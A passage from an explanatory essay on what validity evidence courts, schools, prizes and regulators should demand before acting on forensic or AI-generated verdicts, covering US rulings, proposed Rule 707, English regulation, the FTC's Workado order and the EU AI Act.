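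Some judges counted trials as tests. A federal judge in Indiana wrote in 2000 that fingerprint methods had been tested for roughly 100 years in adversarial proceedings. But testing a method requires knowing who actually left the print, and a trial does not usually reveal that.

Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, came close to enforcing the Daubert factors in January 2002. He ruled that fingerprint examiners could describe similarities between prints but could not tell the jury that they came from the same person, partly because nobody had measured the error rate. He reversed himself in March, citing among other reasons a lack of evidence that certified FBI examiners made too many mistakes. Two years later, FBI examiners wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombings. Later studies suggest that Pollak's second decision was right about fingerprints in general, but the same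 reasoning would support admitting any technique whose mistakes go undetected.

Defendants also often lack the means to challenge an expert. Anthony Ray Hinton went on trial for murder in Alabama in 1986, and the case depended on whether bullets had come from his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert. The only one he found at that price was an engineer with sight in one eye who had trouble using the laboratory's microscope. The jury convicted Hinton, and he spent nearly 30 years in prison. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the lawyer's failure to ask for more money was constitutionally inadequate.

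The legal scholar Brandon Garrett and the Innocence Project's Peter Neufeld published a broader study in 2009. They read the trial transcripts of 137 exonerated people whose prosecutors had called forensic analysts to testify. In 82 of the trials (60%), an analyst drew conclusions that the science did not support. Defence lawyers seldom questioned the analysts about those conclusions or had an expert of their own.

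Judges have also been stricter in civil cases. In 2000 the legal scholar Michael Risinger reviewed reported decisions that cited Daubert. Civil defendants, often companies, usually won when they challenged the reliability of a plaintiff's expert, while criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged the government's. Reported decisions are not a random sample, and prosecutors may have offered better evidence on average than people suing drug companies, but that would not explain why judges admitted bite-mark and microscopic hair comparisons. Large companies can also pay several scientists to look for flaws in the other side's study, which a public defender with a hundred other clients usually cannot do.

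Many lawyers and judges think the legal system corrects such mistakes in other ways. In Daubert, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the usual remedies for "shaky but admissible evidence". In 2009 the Court ruled that prosecutors cannot use a laboratory's certificate to prove that a substance is cocaine unless the analyst is available for questioning, which may expose incompetence or fraud.

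Later rulings sometimes correct earlier ones. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled four to three that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could still have said that the marks were consistent with that gun. The majority had studied the black-box tests, including the dispute over how to count inconclusive answers. The Daubert standard is supposed to work this way, but the court could do this only because researchers had run the tests and the defence had lawyers and experts who could explain them.

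Cross-examination has a similar limitation. A lawyer can ask an examiner how often they are wrong, but if no one has measured the error rate, the examiner can honestly reply that they know of no mistakes. And most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in those cases no jury hears the evidence and no one cross-examines the examiner.

### Rulings on AI output

When a human expert relies on AI, the ordinary rules for experts apply, and judges have enforced them fairly strictly. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), the Saratoga County case in which the judge asked Copilot whether it could be trusted, the expert who had used Copilot could not remember his prompt or say which sources it had used. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, found that Copilot gave slightly different sums, all close to $950,000, when court staff entered the same question on different computers. That variation might not matter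 for a rough check. The missing prompt was more serious because nobody could repeat what the expert had done. Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether it meets the Frye test.

In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (Delaware, 2025), an expert used two commercial tools to estimate what some patents were worth, and the judge excluded both analyses (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The expert could not explain how the first tool calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the second, an AI tool, but gave equal weight to each of its inputs, including the number of inventors, without showing that they had anything to do with a patent's value. The second analysis is a clear example of invalidity, because even if the tool calculated its score perfectly, the score did not measure what the expert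 said it did.

A defendant lost a similar argument in *State v. Puloka* (2024). Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence and wanted to show the jury a phone video that a video editor had sharpened with AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the prosecution's expert testified that the software had added and removed detail. Like the unmasked faces that Grok produced, the enhanced version contained information that the camera had not recorded. The judge excluded it because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method, but the jury could still watch the original.

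When no expert is involved, judges have less information for assessing a technique. In *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 federal appeals court decision, a woman suspected that someone was stealing her mail. She posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but the court accepted her test as a sufficient foundation. It applied Rule 901(b)(9), which requires a party to offer some evidence that a process produces an accurate result.

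One successful trial is very weak evidence by itself, because by the formula for tests without mistakes it rules out only error rates above 95%. The court was still probably right about the AirTag, since millions of people use them and quickly notice when the map shows their keys in the wrong place. But the reporter, the law professor who drafts the committee's papers, warned that a party could get evidence from a far more doubtful machine admitted under the same low standard.

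Courts can also exclude such evidence. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted phone network. The defence argued that the police had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. Prosecutors had only a certificate saying in general terms where the files came from, and no witness who could explain how the messages were decrypted and organised. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without better proof of their accuracy.

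Courts sometimes consider an AI system's mistake only after it has caused harm. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police over an arrest based largely on a wrong face-recognition match. The officers had no training in the software, which had searched a database of mostly people of colour with traffic tickets. The judge allowed his claim about the lack of training to go ahead.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

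Suppose that instead of calling an expert about Ana's letter, the prosecutors call a police officer, who testifies, "I gave the letter to ChatGPT, and it concluded that she wrote it." Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the officer is not testifying as an expert. Another rule stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require special knowledge, but the officer could reply that the opinion is ChatGPT's. The ban on hearsay, meaning secondhand statements offered as proof of what they say, covers only statements by people. The conclusion might therefore face less scrutiny when it comes from an officer who cannot defend it than when it comes from an expert, who would have to.

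Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026. The first version covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "simple scientific instruments".

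The committee received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, Furman counts three that supported the rule as written, 27 that wanted changes and 27 that opposed it.

The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) objects that the rule is too broad. The association represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, and its members constantly use evidence from machines, such as surveillance video, phone locations and the devices that record a lorry driver's hours. Under the published text, the other side might demand a reliability hearing about all of this evidence, and about a patient's electronic chart too. A nurse who checked the chart for allergies can testify about what it said but cannot vouch for the hospital's software. The association asked the committee to pause and write a narrower rule aimed at machine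 learning. It also doubted that a court could find a system's methods reliable when even its developers cannot fully explain them.

The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, an article by the expert witness directory LexVisio. That argument fits cases like *Weber*, where there was an expert to question, but it does not explain what would stop the police officer.

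The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the proposed rule's aim but feared that its text would encourage unreliable evidence, because lawyers would take conditions for using AI without an expert as permission to do so. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

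Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has written about machine evidence for years, defended the idea at the committee's meeting on May 7, 2026. Roth used the example of Cellebrite, software that police use to search phones. Besides copying a phone's contents, the software can analyse them to infer who the owner's key contacts are. Roth pointed out that under the current rules a judge could admit that inference through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability, which Roth considered untenable.

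A representative of the federal public defenders said that such evidence was already turning up in their cases. The Justice Department replied that the problem was still hypothetical and that judges already had enough power to demand an expert. Both may be partly right, since prosecutors and defenders could disagree about whether a program's output amounts to an expert opinion. Cases in which defendants pleaded guilty after seeing such evidence would also be hard to count.

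### An expert, a test or an explanation

The committee had already drafted a better version by then. It covers AI output that is "offered without an expert witness, but would be subject to Rule 702" if a person testified to it. The party offering the output must notify the other side in advance and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances. The draft drops the exception for simple instruments because the definition of AI is meant to exclude them.

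The notes accompanying the draft rule are more useful than the rule itself. Under the notes, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The party offering it can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate.

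That order of priorities is sensible, because a jury could hear an accurate explanation of how language models predict words and still not know how often the chatbot attributes a letter to the wrong person.

*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether, once the judge admits the output, anyone can properly test it at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Ana's lawyer could show that the same chatbot gives a different answer to a reworded question, or call an expert for the defence. The notes also suggest that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. But Ana would have to pay for her expert, while the officer's question to ChatGPT cost almost nothing.

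In May, the committee decided to discuss the revised rule with technical experts and trial lawyers at its October meeting in Boston instead of sending it out for another round of comments. Those discussions have not produced a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disagreement about the burden on lawyers and even about how to define AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Models change completely in that time, so a rule that requires testing would stay useful longer than one written around a particular technology.

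### Treating the chatbot as an absent witness

In October 2026 Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposed a different way to close the gap. He would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A witness generally cannot tell the jury, "My neighbour told me that Ana wrote the letter." Under Bellin's proposal, the witness generally could not say, "ChatGPT told me that Ana wrote the letter," either. The hearsay rules have many exceptions, which could help courts decide which AI statements to admit.

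The proposal has a practical advantage over Rule 707 because the judge would not need to hold a hearing on how language models work. The officer's testimony would be inadmissible unless the prosecutors found an exception to the hearsay rules, which judges apply every day.

Courts exclude hearsay mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement, and the usual solution is to call that person as a witness. Furman's report calls the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin could answer that this is a reason to be more careful with AI evidence. A harder problem is that many hearsay exceptions depend on circumstances that make people more likely to be truthful or accurate, such as a business's need to keep correct records. A company that asked a chatbot the same question every day and filed the answers would not make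 them any more accurate. Whichever exception they used, courts would still need to know how often the system is wrong to sort good AI evidence from bad.

Bellin's approach would also have to distinguish AI from ordinary machines. A witness may testify that a clock showed noon, and nobody wants to make that hearsay. The committee had the same difficulty with "machine-generated" evidence.

Whether a recording is genuine or fabricated is a separate question. Under the present rules, a jury can usually see a video if a witness recognises the people in it, even though a good fake would fool that witness too. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such disputes. The party challenging the video would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that someone made it with AI. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the video was more likely than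 not genuine. The committee has also held this draft back. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who replied to a survey had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

### England puts more of the checking before the trial

In the United States, a laboratory may have to defend its method only if someone objects. England and Wales require laboratories to do more in advance. Parliament gave the Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, legal powers in 2021, and the regulator's code of practice took effect in October 2023. The code covers a list of forensic activities in criminal cases, such as DNA analysis. Organisations that carry out these activities must validate their methods and check that their staff are competent. Many of the activities also require accreditation from an outside body. The regulator can investigate an organisation and order it to stop an activity that puts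 the course of justice at risk.

This helps a defendant who cannot afford an expert, because the laboratory must do the work whether or not anyone challenges it. The judge still decides whether evidence is admissible. Evidence from a laboratory that breaks the code can be admitted, though the court may take the breach into account. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a statutory reliability test for expert evidence, somewhat like Daubert. The government declined to introduce one, partly because it was unsure of the cost, and judges instead received a list of factors to consider.

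The code might not cover the officer's use of the chatbot either, because it regulates only listed activities. English law has also trusted computers too readily. Since Parliament repealed an earlier safeguard in 1999, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the following years, courts convicted hundreds of local post office operators of theft or false accounting, often because an accounting system called Horizon recorded money as missing. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls. The defendants needed evidence of those faults to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of it. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024, and in January 2025 the government began consulting on whether to change the presumption.

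## What validity evidence AI-backed judgments should need

The post office operators convicted on Horizon's figures had to prove that a computer was wrong. The history of forensic science supports the opposite rule, under which whoever acts on a technical verdict must first show how often such verdicts are right. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Courts and investigators accepted confident forensic verdicts although nobody had measured how often they were wrong.
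2. Because nobody had measured this, wrong outcomes continued for decades without anyone noticing.
3. Most of the verdicts that people request from AI systems are in the same position.
4. Measured error rates, limits on what experts may claim, and records of outcomes exposed the harm in forensic science and reduced it.
5. Therefore, AI-backed judgments with serious consequences should need the same three things.

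The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that whoever acts on the verdict should bear the burden of proof, not the person it may harm. PCAST relied on a similar premise when it rejected the comparison between forensic science and medicine, where patients consent.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is only that courts accepted verdicts without measurement, and it holds even for fingerprints, the best candidate for a counterexample. Courts accepted fingerprints for about a century without a measured error rate, and the FBI's study later found very few false identifications. An untested method can therefore be a good one. But the same courts accepted bite marks for much the same reasons, so acceptance by a court did not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

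The second premise is too strong, though "partly because nobody had measured this" would be accurate. Morgan found that nearly all the fingerprint errors in wrongful convictions involved fraud or uncertified examiners who broke basic rules, and a published error rate would not have prevented those errors. In Harris County, a laboratory check was already due when people pleaded guilty based on street drug tests. Measurement mattered most where honest examiners followed the accepted practice and the practice was wrong, as in hair comparison.

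The third premise faces a more serious objection, because AI systems are much easier to test than people. A language model can judge thousands of texts in a day, while fingerprint examiners have to work through each pair of prints. Desai and colleagues have already tested models on AI-written prose, so the premise is false for someone who uses one of those models, with their prompt, to judge an English text. It still holds for accusations of gaslighting and most excuses, though "most" is a plausible guess, because nobody has counted which verdicts people request.

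The conclusion is also easier to accept because testing is cheap. An institution can hardly claim that it couldn't afford to run a model on some old essays. Getting reliable ground truth is harder. A school can collect essays that students wrote under supervision, but nobody has a large set of couples for whom it is known whether one partner was gaslighting the other.

Some AI verdicts also differ from forensic ones in that the user can check them. If a chatbot says that a novel describes a sex act and quotes the page, a librarian can open the book and confirm that the passage exists without knowing the chatbot's error rate. If the chatbot says that the novel has no such passage, the librarian would still need to know how often it overlooks them. The third premise should therefore cover only verdicts that the user cannot check.

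The fourth premise claims that measurement both exposed the harm and reduced it. DNA tests, staged fires and black-box studies provide good evidence that it exposed the harm, but the evidence that it reduced the harm is weaker. The FBI gave up bullet-lead comparison, and prosecutors dropped the Lime Street case after their own experts' experiment. But Congress never created the independent institute that the National Academies proposed, and exonerations take so long that they cannot yet show whether wrongful convictions have become rarer. Because institutions may not act on the mistakes that tests reveal, an institution that tests an AI system should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the system.

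### Objections to the conclusion

A test result for a language model can go out of date within months because companies keep replacing their models. A new version may be better on average and still make more mistakes on one kind of text. For breathalysers, NHTSA required manufacturers to report every design change. A school could similarly keep its test essays and run them through each new version.

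This objection is partly right, because a student may appeal after the company has withdrawn the model, and then nobody can repeat the verdict. The school could avoid this by keeping a downloaded model, but downloadable models are less accurate, and a repeatable verdict from a weaker model is not obviously fairer. The school can at least save the essay and the model's full reply.

Nobody can validate every question that people might put to a general chatbot, but institutions tend to ask one question many times, and they can test that question. Testing Justin Fox's prompt once, with a definition of DEI and a few hundred grants, would have covered all 1,162 descriptions. Someone who asks once about their partner has no such test to consult and never will, so for private questions the only sensible limits are on what people do with the answer.

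The human alternative may also be worse. In Tan and colleagues' test of everyday photos, people often called real pictures fake, while the AI models never did. An insurer that banned the models and relied on its staff to judge photos by eye might accuse many more honest customers. This objection is right, so the insurer should try its existing method and the AI method on the same photos and compare the mistakes. Otherwise, it cannot know whether its staff are worse.

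A group of teachers and an AI detector can have the same average accuracy but distribute their errors differently. Teachers have different prejudices about prose, so a student whom one teacher suspects may have no trouble with the next. If every course uses the same detector, a student whose style triggers false positives may be accused in all of them.

Finally, strict demands could keep out useful evidence, including evidence that helps the accused. Suppose a student accused of using AI has no drafts but can show that a good detector rated the essay human. If the detector misses 3% of AI-written essays and passes nearly all human ones, that result is about 33 times as probable for an honest student as for a cheat. If it misses 20%, the worst rate Epoch AI found when it asked models to imitate an author, the ratio falls to 5, which is still useful evidence. A school could reasonably accept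 weaker evidence for clearing a student than for punishing one, because it considers a wrongful punishment worse. That reasoning does not cover every favourable verdict. An insurer that accepts a fake photo as real passes the cost on to other customers, and when the judges of a writing prize clear a cheat, another writer loses money.

### Requirements that rise with the stakes

The table sets out what a verdict might need at five levels. The levels are an inference from the evidence in the last column, and no regulator uses them.

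| Use of the verdict | Example | What it should need | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Which of two films sounds more fun | Nothing | Kane's principle that evidence should match the claim |
| Private decision | Whether to leave a partner | Facts from outside the chat before any step that is hard to undo | Cronbach and Meehl's warning about "terminal decisions" |
| Lead | Whether to ask a student about an essay | Evidence that the method beats guessing on similar cases; a rule that the lead is not proof | Inference; the Detroit settlement for the rule |
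| Loss that a person can appeal | A lower mark or a cancelled grant | A written definition; an error rate from matching cases; a fixed model and prompt; a "cannot tell" option; a chance to reply | Wallach and colleagues for the definition; PCAST for the error rate; inference for the rest |
| Punishment or public accusation | Expulsion, dismissal or arrest | All of that, plus tests by people with no stake in the result, independent evidence and a log of reversals | PCAST for the testers; the Detroit settlement for independent evidence; inference from the exoneration records for the log |

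How much validity evidence an AI-backed judgment needs depends on what people do with the answer. Asking Grok what a masked agent might look like is idle curiosity, but the picture needs stronger evidence once someone posts it with a name.

At the upper levels, an institution also has to decide how accurate is accurate enough. PCAST's ceiling of 5% for false positives is much too high for screening, where most of the people checked are innocent. It is better to start from the share of flags that should be right, *q*, and work backwards. With sensitivity *S* and base rate *B*, the highest acceptable false positive rate is

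*F* = *SB*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *B*)].

The table assumes a sensitivity of 97% and an institution that wants 95% of its flags to be right. The last column uses the upper bound of 3/*n* for a test with no mistakes.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | Highest acceptable false positive rate | Human essays the detector must pass without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57% | about 530 |
| 1% | 0.05% | about 5,800 |
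| 0.1% | 0.005% | about 58,700 |

A rarer offence requires a larger test. A school that expects very little cheating would need to test the detector on more human-written essays than it could ever collect, so it should not punish anyone on a flag alone, however good the detector seems. The choice of 95% is a moral decision that testing cannot settle.

Medicine has a checklist for reporting tests of this kind, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). It covers the test's intended use, how researchers chose the participants and established the right answers, which cut-off they fixed beforehand and what they did with indeterminate results. STARD-AI, a version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, has 18 new or modified items for tests that use AI, including details of the data, the model and possible bias. A detector is in effect a diagnostic test for texts, so most of the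 items apply to it too. But STARD-AI sets no minimum accuracy, so a clearly reported study could satisfy the whole checklist even if it found the detector useless.

### A worked example: screening a prize

Suppose a short-story prize wants to check its entries for AI use. Like the Caine Prize, it bans AI-generated text even after a person has edited it. All the figures in this example are invented.

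No current method can reliably tell whether a 4,000-word story still contains a single chatbot sentence. The organisers therefore ask only whether a language model produced more than half of the story's wording, a narrower question than whether the writer followed their rule. A flag suggests that the writer broke the rule, but a pass does not establish that the writer kept it.

The organisers record the model version, the settings and the prompt, which asks the model to estimate, from 0 to 1, the share of a story's wording that came from AI. They run the prompt three times on each story. If all three estimates are at least 0.8, they flag the story, and if all three are at most 0.2, it passes. Any other result counts as "cannot tell".

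The prize's archive is the best source of human stories for the test. Entries from before 2022 are the right length, come from the right countries and are mostly unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. With the writers' permission, the organisers take one story from each of 7,000 writers. They use 1,000 to adjust the prompt and thresholds, and keep the other 6,000 for the test. They also produce 600 AI stories in three ways.

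| Test stories | Flag | Cannot tell | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 by people | 1 | 180 | 5,819 |
| 200 by AI, from a simple prompt | 194 | 4 | 2 |
| 200 by AI, imitating a named author | 150 | 20 | 30 |
| 200 by AI, one-third rewritten by a person | 90 | 50 | 60 |

The method wrongly flagged one of the 6,000 test stories, so the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.08%. But the organisers plan to screen only the 60 longlisted stories. Judges do not choose those at random, and polished prose might look more like a chatbot's. The test included 300 stories that had reached a longlist. The method flagged none of them, which gives a looser upper bound of 1%.

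Suppose three of this year's 60 stories came from simple prompts and people wrote the other 57. The method should catch about 2.9 of the three. At a false positive rate of 0.08%, it would also flag 0.05 human stories on average, so about 1.5% of flags would be wrong. At a rate of 1%, it would flag 0.57 human stories on average, and 16% of flags would be wrong. The organisers cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, so they should not disqualify anyone based on a flag alone.

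Human stories from 2019 may also be easier to classify than new ones, because people who now read chatbot prose every day may have picked up some of its habits. The organisers could test the method on 200 new stories written at supervised workshops. If it flagged none, the bound for recent writing would still be 1.5%.

Stories with a **"cannot tell"** result stay in the competition. The result is poor grounds for accusing a writer, even though it is about eight times as common for the partly rewritten AI stories as for human ones. If one of the 60 stories is a partly rewritten AI story and people wrote the rest, about seven in eight "cannot tell" results will belong to honest writers.

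**Independent evidence.** In the call for entries, the organisers tell writers to keep their drafts. They then ask everyone on the longlist for drafts, notes or emailed copies, and give these to a panel that does not know which stories the method flagged, which avoids the mistake the FBI made when it checked the Mayfield match. The organisers disqualify a story only if the method flags it and the panel finds positive evidence of AI use, such as a draft that still contains a chatbot's offer to make the ending sadder. Missing drafts do not count as evidence.

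Some cheats will keep their places under this rule. The organisers accept that because a false accusation could damage a writer's career, while an undetected cheat mainly takes a place from another writer. Losing a place is also a real harm, and the organisers of a prize with more money at stake might choose differently.

A flagged writer receives a private letter with the question, the model's quotations and the test results. In those tests, the method flagged one of 6,000 stories that people wrote before 2022, and none of 300 on earlier longlists. The letter does not describe the story as "99.98% likely to be AI", because that would confuse the false positive rate with the chance that this writer is innocent. The writer has a month to reply, and nobody publishes their name in the meantime.

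The organisers keep a log of each flag, the reply, the decision and any later reversal, and publish the totals every year. They also agree in advance to stop using the method if the log shows three wrong flags in one year, and not to resume until they find out why. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, three or more wrong flags among 57 human stories would happen only about 2% of the time. The log cannot reveal the AI stories that passed, though the panel may notice some when it reads the drafts.

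If the company replaces the model, the organisers repeat the test. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $27 per 1,000 documents, one pass through the 6,600 test stories would cost about $180. The stories are longer than most of the texts used to calculate that price, and the method needs three runs, so the actual cost might be a few thousand dollars. Asking 7,000 writers for permission would probably take more work than everything else combined.

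### The seller's duty: the Workado order

The prize's organisers do all the validation in this example, but the company that sells a detector could do much of it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced a limited duty of this kind. Workado advertised that its detector could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the complaint alleged that the model had been tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. The model classified non-academic AI text correctly about 53% of the time.

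An official at the FTC said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair if 53% is the accuracy on an even mix of human and AI texts. If 53% is the share of AI texts the detector caught, the comparison also depends on how many human texts it wrongly flagged. A detector that catches 53% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts is far better than a coin toss. Neither reading supports the claim of 98%.

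The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" before advertising how well any AI detector works. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must keep the test data and protocols, any records of how it kept training texts out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. It must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customers' complaints. A prize or a school could keep the same kinds of records.

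The order applies only to Workado and regulates only its claims, so the company may sell an inaccurate detector as long as it does not mislead anyone about how well it works. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already required sufficient evidence. The FTC's draft for public comment would have required Workado to describe its evidence online, but the final order does not. The order therefore gives students flagged by the detector no right to see the tests. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, says that the standards for such evidence are still developing.

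### What the European Union requires, and when

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning some uses and setting conditions for others, regardless of what the seller advertises. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 44*), there is scientific reason for concern because these systems have limited reliability, are not specific enough and do not generalise well.

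Outside workplaces and education, the Act mostly treats emotion recognition as "high-risk", which means legal but subject to conditions. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls this a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, since lawmakers doubted the science but banned the technology only in narrow cases. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points to a second reason for the ban, the unequal power of employers and workers. That reason doesn't explain why the ban leaves out police stations, since the European Commission itself says that police use of AI can involve "a significant degree of power imbalance". Yet the Commission treats software that reads a suspect's facial expressions during an interrogation as high-risk rather than banned. There is little reason to expect such software to work on a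 suspect if it cannot tell what an employee feels.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* also lists as high-risk the use of AI by police and border authorities to detect lies, and its use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, help judges interpret facts and law, and detect forbidden behaviour by students during tests. Companies that provide these systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them and state their accuracy in the instructions, which comes close to a legal requirement for a measured error rate.

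The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unmodified. A police force could therefore buy a lie detector in 2027 and use it for more than two years before these rules applied to it.

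The categories also have gaps. In its examples, the European Commission counts software that checks a video for manipulation or assesses a witness's credibility as evaluating the reliability of evidence. It excludes software that sharpens an image, because that software only processes material for human experts, and software that matches the marks on a bullet to a database. Past cases suggest that the excluded software needs testing just as much. The enhanced video in *Puloka* contained detail that the camera had not recorded, and a database search led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield. The list also omits literary prizes, and it is unclear whether checking a take-home essay counts as monitoring students "during tests".

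Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so classifying a general chatbot requires deciding what it is for. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft, the purpose of a broadly marketed system includes high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude those uses if the marketing promotes them. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that under the draft a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person makes the final decision.

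### Who should do what

AI companies' rules rely heavily on human reviewers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy calls for review by a qualified professional in several sensitive fields. Neither policy requires an error rate. Human review helps if the reviewer knows something the model does not, such as what a student said in class. The acting chairman of the humanities agency had the final say over the list of grants, but a one-line rationale gave him little basis for correcting it.

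The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* divide this work better, making a test's developer and user jointly responsible for validation. The user takes on more of that responsibility when using the test for something the developer has not validated. For AI, this suggests three sets of duties.

The developer can best measure general error rates, because it knows the training data and can test each version before release. It should publish results separately for different kinds of material, warn customers before it changes a model and keep old versions available long enough for appeals. If the developer knows its chatbot cannot make a certain judgment, the chatbot should say so when asked for it, since few users will look for a warning on a help page.

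The institution that acts on the verdict should have the main duty to provide validity evidence. Only the institution knows its rule, its cases and what will happen to a person it flags, and it can decide not to use the system. If a seller has tested its detector on undergraduate essays in English, a school can rely on those tests for such essays, but has to do its own for laboratory reports or essays in French. The school should also pay for checking a disputed flag, because the students did not choose the detector and most could not afford an expert.

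Private users cannot run validation studies, and nobody should expect them to. They can describe the other person's side fairly, ask the question again as if they suspected the opposite, and tell anyone they share the verdict with that it came from a chatbot. Disclosing the source matters most, because the next person may be able to check the verdict.

Small institutions could share the work. NHTSA tests breathalysers so that each American police force doesn't have to validate its own. A national body could do the same for schools by keeping a large, unpublished collection of student essays and testing every detector on it after each update. Each school would then only need to check a few hundred of its own essays to see whether the published error rates were roughly right for its students.
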